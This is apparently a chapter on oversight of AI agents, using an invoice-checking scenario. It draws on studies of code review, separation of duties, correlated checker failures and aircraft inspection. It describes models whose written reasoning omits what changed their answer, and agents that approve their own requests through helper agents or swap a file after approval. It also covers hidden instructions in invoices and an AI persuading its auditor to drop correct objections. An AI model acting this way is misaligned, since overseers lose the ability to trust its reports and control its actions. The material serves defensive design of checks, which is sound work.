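A record with good answers to all ten questions can still be false. Brandes rewrote one record so that a split vote appeared unanimous, and it passed every check. A reviewer could catch the change by comparing the record with the voting system's log. The manager has no log to compare with the agent's stated reasons, because no mail gateway or database records why a model chose $51.

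### When the stated reason is not the real one

A language model's explanation of a choice does not necessarily reflect what led to that choice. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it does.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and answering exam questions is very different from work such as handling invoices, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But the experiment shows that a model can write out its reasoning at length and still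 omit something that changed its answer.

Suppose the toner supplier's invoice also contains the sentence "Please do not query small currency differences", and the agent's note mentions only the exchange rate. The manager can look up the rate and decide whether it justifies the $51, which may be enough for this payment. But she would be unwise to use the note to predict what the agent will do next. If the sentence influenced the agent, the agent might accept an unjustified 2% difference from another supplier who includes the same request.

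She could adapt the researchers' method by running the agent on copies of the invoice, some with the sentence and some without. Each version needs several runs because an agent may decide differently when it repeats a task. If the agent accepts $51 mainly when the sentence is present, the note left out an important influence. This tests only the influences she thinks of, and doing it for every decision would take too long.

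When a choice comes up often, she can make it herself instead of relying on the agent's reasons. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a coding assistant around this idea, using the QOC format. Before it writes code, the assistant asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, saves the answers in an editable list, and creates tests for each answer. In a study, 14 programmers understood the finished code more accurately with this assistant than with an ordinary planning agent. Early users felt overwhelmed when too many questions appeared at once, so the assistant shows five at a time.

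Before it starts, an invoice agent could ask whether to accept differences that exchange rates explain. The manager would probably remember the one-cent tolerance and say no. A program could then apply her answer to all 500 invoices, and the recorded reason would be the rule that determined the result. She would still need the agent's notes for decisions she can't reduce to a rule, such as whether two descriptions refer to the same paper.

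## Code review and engineering change records

Software teams usually ask a second programmer to review a change rather than rely on the author's own reasons for thinking it is right. Suppose the company has a small program that matches invoices to purchase orders. After the short delivery on invoice 217, the finance manager asks a coding agent to make the program check the warehouse's receiving notes too. A reviewer would normally read the agent's code before the change affects any payment.

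### Formal inspection

Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a strict form of this check that IBM used on its own software. An inspection team has about four members. The designer planned the program, the coder writes it and the tester tries it out. The moderator runs the inspection, and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The team works through five steps:

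1. *Overview.* The team learns what the program is for and how its design works.
2. *Preparation.* Each member studies the documents alone, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. *Inspection meeting.* A reader, usually the coder, explains the material in his own words and covers every piece of logic at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator writes it down and the reader carries on. The team doesn't look for solutions, because that would distract it from finding the next error.
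4. *Rework.* The designer or coder fixes every error on the list.
5. *Follow-up.* The moderator makes sure of the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

The defect log records each error's location, type and severity, and whether something is missing, wrong or extra. One entry in Fagan's sample log says that a name check at line 172 runs one time too few, and classifies this as a major logic error.

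At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program of 4,439 statements found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another eight per thousand, and nobody found any more in the first six months of use, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. This was only one fairly small program, and the inventor of the method reported the result, but few later studies of review have counted the errors that reviewers missed as well as those they found.

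Fagan estimated that one inspection of systems software takes 90 to 100 person-hours, with meetings of no more than two hours because teams start to miss errors after that.

### Review of a small change

Most software teams now use a lighter process. The author makes a small change and sends it to a reviewer with a written description. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side and comments on particular lines. The author then edits the code or replies, and the reviewer approves the change when no issues remain. Automated tests and style checks usually run during this process.

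*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million changes that went through this process at Google between 2014 and 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Half of the developers spent at most 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Google encourages small changes partly because reviewers make fewer useful comments on large ones.

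### What people expect and what reviewers find

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 code reviewers at Microsoft, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. They also sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject.

Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing code for 44% of both the programmers and the managers. Only 78 of the 570 review comments (14%) concerned defects, and most of those were about simple slips, such as a special case the code's author had forgotten. About twice as many (29%) suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as removing unused code.

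The second most common kind of comment was about understanding the change, including questions about why it was made. Programmers also thought that finding defects required more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that reviewers find few deep defects largely because they don't understand the change well enough.

Similarly, of 44 Google developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only two said that the review comments had found a bug, yet all 44 considered code review at Google valuable. The early employee who introduced it there mainly wanted developers to write code that others could understand.

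Neither study shows that reviewers miss most defects, because the researchers counted what reviewers wrote without knowing how many defects there were to find. A reviewer can't find a bug in a correct change, and one comment about a security hole may matter more than a hundred about variable names. But a company that relies on review mainly to catch serious errors is expecting a result that was uncommon in both studies.

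### A change record for the matching program

An *engineering change record* is a document that stays with a product after someone alters its design. It describes what changed and why, what else the change affects, how it was tested, how to undo it and who approved it. A code review records part of this, but the author may never write down what else the change affects or how to undo it unless the team asks.

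For the agent's change to the matching program, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What records can supply | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Version 41 becomes version 42. The program puts an invoice on hold if it bills for more than the receiving note lists. | The exact lines, from the version control system | Nothing |
| Why | On invoice 217, the supplier billed 40 boxes and delivered 36. | The manager's request, the invoice and the receiving note | Whether a hold is the right response |
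| What it affects | The weekly payment program, which skips invoices on hold | A list of the programs that use the changed code | Which suppliers and staff it affects, and whether they can accept the delay |
| How it was tested | All 14 automated tests passed, and invoice 217 goes on hold. | The results, from the test server's log | Whether these tests are enough |
| How to undo it | Restore version 41 and release the invoices on hold. | The old version and a list of the invoices | Which invoices to release, since some deliveries may really be short |
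| Who approved it | Blank until the review | The approver's account, the version and the time | The approval itself |

Every entry here is true, but the change has a serious defect. The company receives invoices for services such as cleaning, and the warehouse doesn't write receiving notes for those. Version 42 treats a missing note as a delivery of zero, so it puts all of these invoices on hold. The agent tested only invoices for goods, and the new lines don't mention services. An accounts clerk filling in the "what it affects" field would probably think of the service invoices.

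### What an approval certifies

When a programmer approves version 42, her approval certifies that someone using her account, which had permission to approve, accepted that version at the recorded time. It also certifies her judgement on whatever the team's rules require an approver to check. At Google, the rules cover whether someone responsible for that part of the program has agreed to the change and whether the code follows the company's conventions. One reviewer can usually check both.

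Her approval does not certify that:

- she read every line or ran the program
- the agent's description is accurate
- the tests include the cases that matter, such as a cleaning invoice
- the program has no defects
- version 43 is acceptable, even if it differs by a single line.

Sadowski and colleagues found that reviewers at Google approved most changes without comment. Many of those changes were tiny, so the reviewers may have had nothing to add. But an approval without comments looks the same whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or approved it immediately.

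Fagan's inspection report contains more evidence of the reviewers' work. In his sample, the moderator signed a summary that listed 9.0 person-hours of preparation and 8.8 of meetings, along with the number of errors found. Modern review tools could supply similar evidence. Google's tool logs when a reviewer opens a change and looks at the differences, and Sadowski and colleagues used those logs to estimate reviewing time. A company could show the estimated time next to each approval, although a reviewer can have a change open without reading it.

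### What reviewers assume about the author

Reviewers usually assume that the author understands the change. A programmer in the accounts department would have heard about the short delivery and might know about the cleaners. The agent has only its instruction and the files it opened, and it can write an equally confident description whether or not it understands the change. The reviewer can check this by asking the agent what version 42 will do with an invoice that has no receiving note, then running that case. The test also works for human authors, who need it less often because their colleagues know what they have worked on before.

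The author should also be able to answer questions. Microsoft's reviewers talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. An agent can reply at any hour and write a new test to support its answer. But once the run is over, its explanation of why it chose a hold is a reconstruction from the trace, and the reviewer should treat it as one.

A reviewer's understanding of a change matters more when the author is an agent that won't maintain the code. A human author who will have to repair the program has a reason to keep it simple, and will remember some of it a year later. The next agent to work on the matching program may use another model and will have only the information in the files. Google wanted review to ensure that at least two people knew each piece of code, but when an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who has ever read it.

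Authors also learn from review comments. At Google, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as people get to know the code. A model normally doesn't learn from comments on an agent's change, so the company has to save the lesson somewhere that later runs will read, such as an instruction file in the project.

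Fagan's approach to learning is easier to apply to agents, because much of it doesn't depend on the author's memory. His teams counted errors by type and used the counts to decide what to look for next. If agents keep forgetting to handle invoices that have no receiving notes, the company can add that case to its checklist and automated tests. Fagan also insisted that managers never use inspection results to judge a programmer's performance. That restriction isn't needed for agents, so a company can use the counts to choose between models.

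### When agents write most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling output per engineer with AI in June 2025. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are changes that a developer submits for review and the team then adds to the shared program. The study analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

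Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
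| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, but the number of changes grew enough that people still reviewed more in total. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had little extra attention to give, so most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

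The company's coarse measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Bug fixes, relative to new features, were no more common after AI-written changes than after other changes. The lost human comments may seldom have caught serious bugs, as the Microsoft and Google studies would suggest, and the automated reviewers may have caught some of the bugs. He et al. point out that their measures miss defects nobody has fixed yet, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, so the results rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

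The AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. The data came from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and teams with less AI-written code may have less trouble keeping up with reviews.

He and colleagues could not measure how many defects reviewers catch in agents' changes, because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. A company could test its usual reviewers by planting known errors, such as the cleaning-invoice defect, in copies of agents' changes. The test should include some correct changes, so that a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score.

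### Can automated reviewers make up the difference?

If agents write more code than people can read, other agents can read it. They work quickly, don't get tired, and can look at every change a company makes.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this idea. It introduces a test called CRBugBench, in which each task contains a past change with a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewing agent isn't told that there is a bug, and succeeds if one of its first five comments identifies it. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

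Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change went in, and the agent found 79.6% of that half. The other half got past review and were discovered later, and the agent found 64.2% of those. An automated reviewer working alongside people could therefore have caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that escaped. If it had replaced the people, it would have missed about a fifth of the bugs they caught.

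These scores don't reflect false alarms. An agent that makes one correct comment and four mistaken ones gets full credit, but a person has to read all five. Many of the changes also date from before coding agents existed, so the results may not hold for code that agents write.

Success rates fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there couldn't be found from the changed lines alone. The cleaning-invoice defect is one of these, since the reviewer has to know something about the warehouse. Agents also did worse on larger changes, and the AI-written changes in the study by He and colleagues had a median of 66 lines, against 41 for the others. Reviewing agents sometimes believed a misleading description of the change. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author might be especially likely to accept the author's mistakes.

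Automated comments may not help human reviewers much either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones. The reviews didn't save them time or make them more confident. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer on average to close.

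CRBugBench found that telling reviewing agents to explore more of the project improved their performance by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Using several agents improved performance by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. The paper also advises companies to give reviewing agents knowledge about the project that the code doesn't contain.

The finance manager could follow this advice by recording that cleaning firms' invoices have no receiving notes, and giving that record to an automated reviewer that reads every change to the matching program. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review. The manager might allow this for changes to a report's layout, but require a person to review any change to code that holds or releases payments. Ideally, the reviewer would be someone who will maintain the program later, since there will be no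 human author to do it.

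## Separating the doer from the approver

A review protects the company only if the agent can't apply its change without the reviewer's approval. Accountants faced the same problem with clerks, and divided the work so that nobody could complete a transaction alone. This arrangement is attractive for agents because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular clerk is honest or careful. But the argument for it depends on assumptions about people that may not be true of two programs.

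### Four functions and four eyes

*Separation of duties* is the rule that no single party may carry out, approve and record the same transaction. Accountants usually keep four functions apart:

- *Authorising:* approving a purchase, a correction or a payment.
- *Holding assets:* controlling money or goods, for example by being able to send a bank transfer.
- *Recording:* entering the transaction in the ledger.
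- *Reconciling:* comparing the ledger with other records, such as the bank's statement, and following up any differences.

A clerk who can both send payments and record them could pay himself and enter the payment as a purchase of paper. Someone else who compares the ledger with suppliers' statements would find a purchase that doesn't appear on any of them.

Clark and Wilson brought the rule into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems were designed mainly to keep secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their data. They wanted computers to let staff change accounts only through approved programs, and to control who could run which program. The division of duties need not be permanent. A clerk might prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long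 as he never issues a cheque for a voucher he prepared.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's catalogue of security controls, lists the rule as control AC-5. An organisation must identify the duties to separate and set people's access permissions to match. According to the copy in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". It also requires different people to administer access and audits. In the invoice job, whoever gives account agent-04 its permissions should not also manage the logs that show how the agent used them.

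The narrower *four-eyes rule* requires two people to approve one decision but doesn't divide the rest of the work. The EU AI Act applies it to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

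Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. The Act therefore requires a second person, but not one from another employer or department. Both must be human, so two agents would not meet the requirement.

### Why two parties should be safer than one

The case for separating duties has four premises:

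1. Someone who controls every step of a transaction can make a mistake, or steal, without anyone noticing.
2. If two people control different steps, a false entry survives only if both get it wrong or both agree to cheat.
3. Two people rarely make the same mistake about the same item.
4. Conspiring is risky for each of them, because the other may refuse and report it, and both could lose their jobs.

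An agent that controls every step can certainly do damage alone. The other three premises need more examination.

### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

Approval from a second account does not always come from a second party. Even without the controller's signed-in session, the invoice agent could approve its own work by starting a helper agent that has permission to approve. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis for the point that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another.

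Jing built a system that separates four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so a persuasive message from the agent can't change its decision.

An approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and the executor accepts each approval only once. In an early version, an approval covered only what the agent said it intended to do, so an agent could get one file approved and substitute another before it ran. Likewise, a controller who approves a correction to invoice 217 has to specify the amount.

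Jing tested the system with disguised commands that the rules should have blocked. These attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could run commands directly, and 7.7% of the time with the full system in place. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. When Jing only told three models to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous, they mostly went ahead anyway.

Separating the roles accounted for only part of the improvement. Without the operating system's sandbox, which limits the files a program can change, 30.8% of the attacks still succeeded. Jing designed both the system and the attacks, and left out collusion between agents. The results are good evidence for putting the controls outside the model, but they don't show what happens when the approver is another agent.

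### When both checkers miss the same error

A *common-cause failure* occurs when two supposedly independent checks fail for the same reason. Two instances of an agent may share several possible causes of failure. They may run on the same model and misread a price list in the same way, or their shared prompt may not mention receiving notes. A faulty connection to the purchasing system could give both the wrong price, or one operator might have configured both badly.

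Suppose each checker misses a given error with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the two always miss the same errors. The covariance of the two misses is the chance that both happen minus p². Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives ρ, and rearranging gives

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, because the second checker misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 20%.

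Adding more checkers has a similar limit. In statistical terms, n checkers with correlation ρ between each pair are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of checkers is worth more than two. The table applies both formulas to a batch with 50 wrong invoices, where each checker misses 20% of the errors.

| Correlation, ρ | Chance that two checkers both miss an error | Errors left out of 50 | Independent checkers that nine are worth |
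|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 1 |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this arithmetic to agents that audit other agents. It cites a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' mistakes. The judges were rating text, so the correlation could be higher or lower for agents that check invoices.

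The correlation between pairs does not determine how much a large panel would miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which checkers of the same kind can never catch some errors and miss the rest at random. With the figures above, about 11.1% of errors would be missed however many copies of the agent checked the work. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study, pointed out that the same pairwise figures fit a model in which errors vary in difficulty but every error can be caught. In that model, ten copies would all miss only about 3.4% of errors. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three checkers on known errors to tell which model is closer.

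In engineering, the *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. An international safety standard gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic equipment of deliberately different designs. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the AI judges' beta factor could be as high as 0.46.

### Twenty-seven programs written apart

Two checkers can make the same mistakes even if they share no parts. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through *N-version programming*, which means having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. This works well if the versions fail independently, since two programs that each fail once in a thousand tests would then fail together only once in a million.

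*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same carefully tested specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

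The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But several versions failed on the same case far more often than expected, and in some cases eight failed. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes their conclusion, which rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

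Some parts of a problem are probably harder for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. If an invoice prices paper by the ream and the order counts it in boxes, the mismatch might likewise confuse agents from two different vendors.

The experiment tested one problem with mostly inexperienced programmers, and supporters of N-version programming disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers objected that critics had described their work inaccurately. They concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and allow for shared errors when they estimate its reliability.

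Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models make extra versions cheap to produce, which makes the question practical again. But if one model writes every version, the versions have much more in common than the students' programs did.

### Would two agents conspire?

Conspirators have to trust each other, and regulators exploit that. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Other members paid €2.93 billion in total.

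Making collusion risky is harder with an agent. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions or stop using it, but its developer can release a slightly altered version with a clean record. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether two agents coordinated deliberately or behaved the same way by accident. Penalties can work during training. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for high prices increased. But those penalties changed how the programs learned, and threatening an agent already at work may have no such effect.

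An agent has no obvious use for stolen money, so two agents seem unlikely to conspire to embezzle as two clerks might. A more realistic danger is a supplier's invoice that contains a hidden instruction to approve it. If both agents read the invoice and run on the same model, the instruction might influence both, even if they never communicate.

A checker can also give way to the agent it is checking. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment in which one AI system defended a decision that the evidence didn't fully support, and another audited it. The test used 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In 25 cases where the first system could not reply, the auditor never wrongly accepted a decision. When the first system could reply, it persuaded the auditor to drop a correct objection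 in 12% of cases without new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

The experiment was small and used artificial cases, but it suggests a sensible precaution. If the checking agent objects that nobody opened the receiving note for invoice 217, it should withdraw the objection only after seeing the note, however reasonable the invoice agent's explanation sounds.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

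Human auditors also give in to pressure, particularly when their income depends on doing so. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves.

For two years, the researchers placed a random selection of factories under different rules. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

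Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. Under the new rules, they reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

The firm that sells an AI checker may worry about losing a client, even though the checker itself doesn't. If the same vendor supplies both the invoice agent and the agent that checks it, that vendor has a commercial reason to prefer a checker that finds few problems. A manager who chose the invoice agent may also prefer a checker that confirms her choice.

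### Grading a checker's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a checker's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects, whereas auditors usually treat it as something a checker either has or lacks.

| Grade | Who controls the checker | What it shares with the agent | What evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own report |
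| 1 | A second team under the same managers | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the agent's provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud service, with a different vendor's model and tools | Signed records, with fingerprints of the log held by an outsider |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component | Records from secure hardware that can prove which program produced them |

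The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only the weakest of the three protections. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets grade 0 if it runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's report. If a vendor won't disclose which model its checker uses, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1.

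They apply the grades to an agent that matches orders, invoices and delivery records, much like the one in the invoice job. Four things go wrong: a supplier's hidden instruction suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice names a different payee, an operator rewrites the log, and two agents secretly coordinate. The researchers then calculate how often a second check would find and report the faults that the agent missed. They ran no agents and chose most of the input values themselves.

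| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An internal team using a second agent from the same model family reveals 5.9% of hidden instructions and duplicate invoices. | Chosen values: 90% of the second agent's misses have a common cause, and the team reports 60% of what the agent finds. Other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%. |
| The same team reveals no rewritten logs or secret coordination. | An assumption that the provider's logs contain no usable evidence of either |
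| An outside firm with another vendor's model, a program with fixed rules and protected records reveals at least 77.3% of each kind of fault. | Chosen values. If the fixed rules help only with duplicate invoices, the figure falls to 45.8%. |
| Nine AI judges are worth about two. | Kohli's measurements, though of judging text and not of auditing |

By the same calculation, an internal team with a different vendor's model, fixed rules and protected records would reveal at least 51.6% of each kind of fault. An outside firm that used the agent's own model family would reveal only 8.9% of faults in three of the four kinds. It therefore seems better to spend money on different technology before an outside firm.

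But the comparison assumes that an outside firm paid by the company it audits would report 90% of what it found. Auditors in Gujarat were paid in a similar way, and their readings were systematically false. So 90% looks optimistic, at least where an auditor would lose a client over an unfavorable report.

The model gives the lowest-grade rule some support. Across all 64 combinations of grades, averaging the three grades overstated the protection in 92.2% of cases, while using the lowest grade overstated it in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it even less often, but the researchers kept the lowest grade partly because it identifies the weakness. The rule can still mislead, since the internal team with different technology gets only grade 1 but outperforms, in the model, a check that earns grade 2 in all three respects.

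### Dividing up the invoice job

The finance manager can give the invoice agent some of the four functions without letting it complete a payment alone.

| Function | In the invoice job | May the invoice agent hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Approving corrections above $100 | No. The controller approves the exact amount from an account the agent can't use. |
| Holding assets | Sending payments and changing suppliers' bank details | No. An agent that could also edit the ledger could create a debt and pay it. |
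| Recording | Entering corrections in the ledger | Yes, if the accounting system rejects unapproved entries above the limit and the database logs every change |
| Reconciling | Comparing the ledger with suppliers' statements | Not for its own entries |

A program can approve corrections below $100 if it adds up all the corrections to each invoice, so that an agent can't split a $120 correction into two of $60. The case-by-case version of the rule for clerks, which lets them approve each other's corrections but not their own, is less useful for agents, because two accounts such as agent-04 and agent-05 may belong to the same model with the same instruction.

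Whether a second agent helps depends on the kind of mistake the first one makes. If the first agent types $702 instead of $720, another copy of the same model will probably notice, because it is unlikely to make the same slip. But if the model tends to misread prices quoted per pair of boxes, another copy may well misread them too, and a different vendor's model would be a better checker.

Changing the model would not help with the short delivery on invoice 217, because an agent from any vendor would probably approve $720 if given only the order and the invoice. A second copy of the original agent could find the mistake if the manager told it to open the warehouse's receiving notes. A program that compares the quantities could also find it, and would share none of the model's weaknesses.

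A second check can also do harm. Suppose 10 of 500 invoices are still wrong, and the second agent holds back 20 correct ones but none of the 10. The company then has 20 unnecessary queries to handle, and the error rate among the invoices that go through rises from 2% to 2.1%.

The manager can test a proposed pair of agents on old invoices, some with errors she has planted, 100 in all, and many correct ones to measure false alarms. If each agent misses 20 errors and their misses are unrelated, she should expect about four errors to be missed by both. If both miss the same 12, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. She should then check what those 12 have in common before paying for a third agent, since the cause may be a document that neither agent opened.

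## Independent inspection in aircraft maintenance

The finance manager can't have a second checker review everything the agent does, so she has to decide which actions need one, and when. Airlines decide this in advance for their mechanics. They list the jobs that a second person must inspect, and an aircraft can't carry passengers again until those inspections are done.

### I did it, I inspected it, it may fly

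*Part 43—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, published in eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, requires anyone who works on an aircraft to make an entry in its maintenance record. Under section 43.9, the entry must describe the work and give the completion date and the name of the person who did it. If the work is satisfactory, the person who approves it adds their signature, certificate number and certificate type. They approve only the work performed, not the rest of the aircraft. Under section 43.5, nobody may approve the aircraft's *return to service* until the entry exists.

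Airlines keep their records under a separate set of rules, Part 121. Section 121.369, in eCFR's *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, requires each airline to designate its *required inspection items*. These must include at least the jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. Under section 121.371, inspectors need a certificate, suitable training and authorisation for the particular inspection, work under an inspection unit, and may not inspect their own work.

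Before the aircraft flies, an authorised person signs a release or a log entry. According to the rule, as reproduced on the website RisingUp, this signature certifies that the work followed the airline's manual, that an authorised person inspected every required item and found the work satisfactory, that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy, and that the aircraft is safe to operate as far as this work is concerned.

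| Statement | Who makes it | What it leaves open | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did this step | The mechanic | Whether the work is good | The logged edit to invoice 217 by account agent-04 |
| I inspected it | A qualified person who did not do the work | Whether anything outside the inspection is wrong | A clerk's record that she compared the invoice with the order and the receiving note |
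| The aircraft may fly | An authorised person, who relies on the other two statements | Defects that nobody knows about | The controller's approval of the payment |

A company that records only "approved" beside an invoice won't know later which of these statements the approver meant. A mechanic's signature also carries more weight than an agent's, because the mechanic has a certificate to lose and the agent doesn't.

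The European rule, Official Journal of the European Union (2021), requires an "error-capturing method" after each *critical maintenance task*, meaning one in which a mistake could directly endanger the flight. One such method is an inspection by a second person. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, also lists functional tests and other checks, and advises combining several methods where necessary.

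Under the CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, the person responsible for the task signs it off only after an independent inspector has found no deficiencies. If an unforeseen shortage leaves only one qualified person available, that person may reinspect their own work, which the US rule forbids. The shortage doesn't count as unforeseen if the firm never assigned a second person to the shift.

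### A windscreen that nobody had to inspect

On 10 June 1990, British Airways Flight 5390 from Birmingham to Malaga was climbing through 17,300 feet when the captain's windscreen blew out. The escaping air pulled the captain halfway out, and cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed at Southampton. All 87 people on board survived.

The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992) found that 84 of the windscreen's 90 bolts were too narrow. A shift maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen between about 3 and 5 a.m. the day before the accident. He chose the bolts by comparing an old one with those in a poorly lit store, although a storekeeper had told him that the job took a different size.

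British rules required a second inspection of flight controls. From 1985 they also required one for "vital points", where a single assembly error could cause a catastrophe, but they exempted older aircraft types, including this one. Even without the exemption, the rules would not have required a second inspection of the windscreen, because the CAA applied "vital point" only to single points, usually in a control system, and not to parts held on by many fasteners.

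That policy seems reasonable if bolts go wrong one at a time. Far fewer than 90 bolts could have held the windscreen against the cabin pressure, so a few bad ones would do no harm. But here one man's choice put the same fault in 84 of them.

The shift manager had several chances to notice his mistake. The bolts sat visibly too deep in their holes. The following night he changed another windscreen and saw that it took a different bolt size from the one he thought he had used, but he decided that the two aircraft must have been built to different standards. The AAIB suggests that engineers are unlikely to detect their own errors because they expect their work to be right. It found that an independent final inspection would have had "a high probability of detecting the error", as quoted in the forum post *Inter check actioned*.

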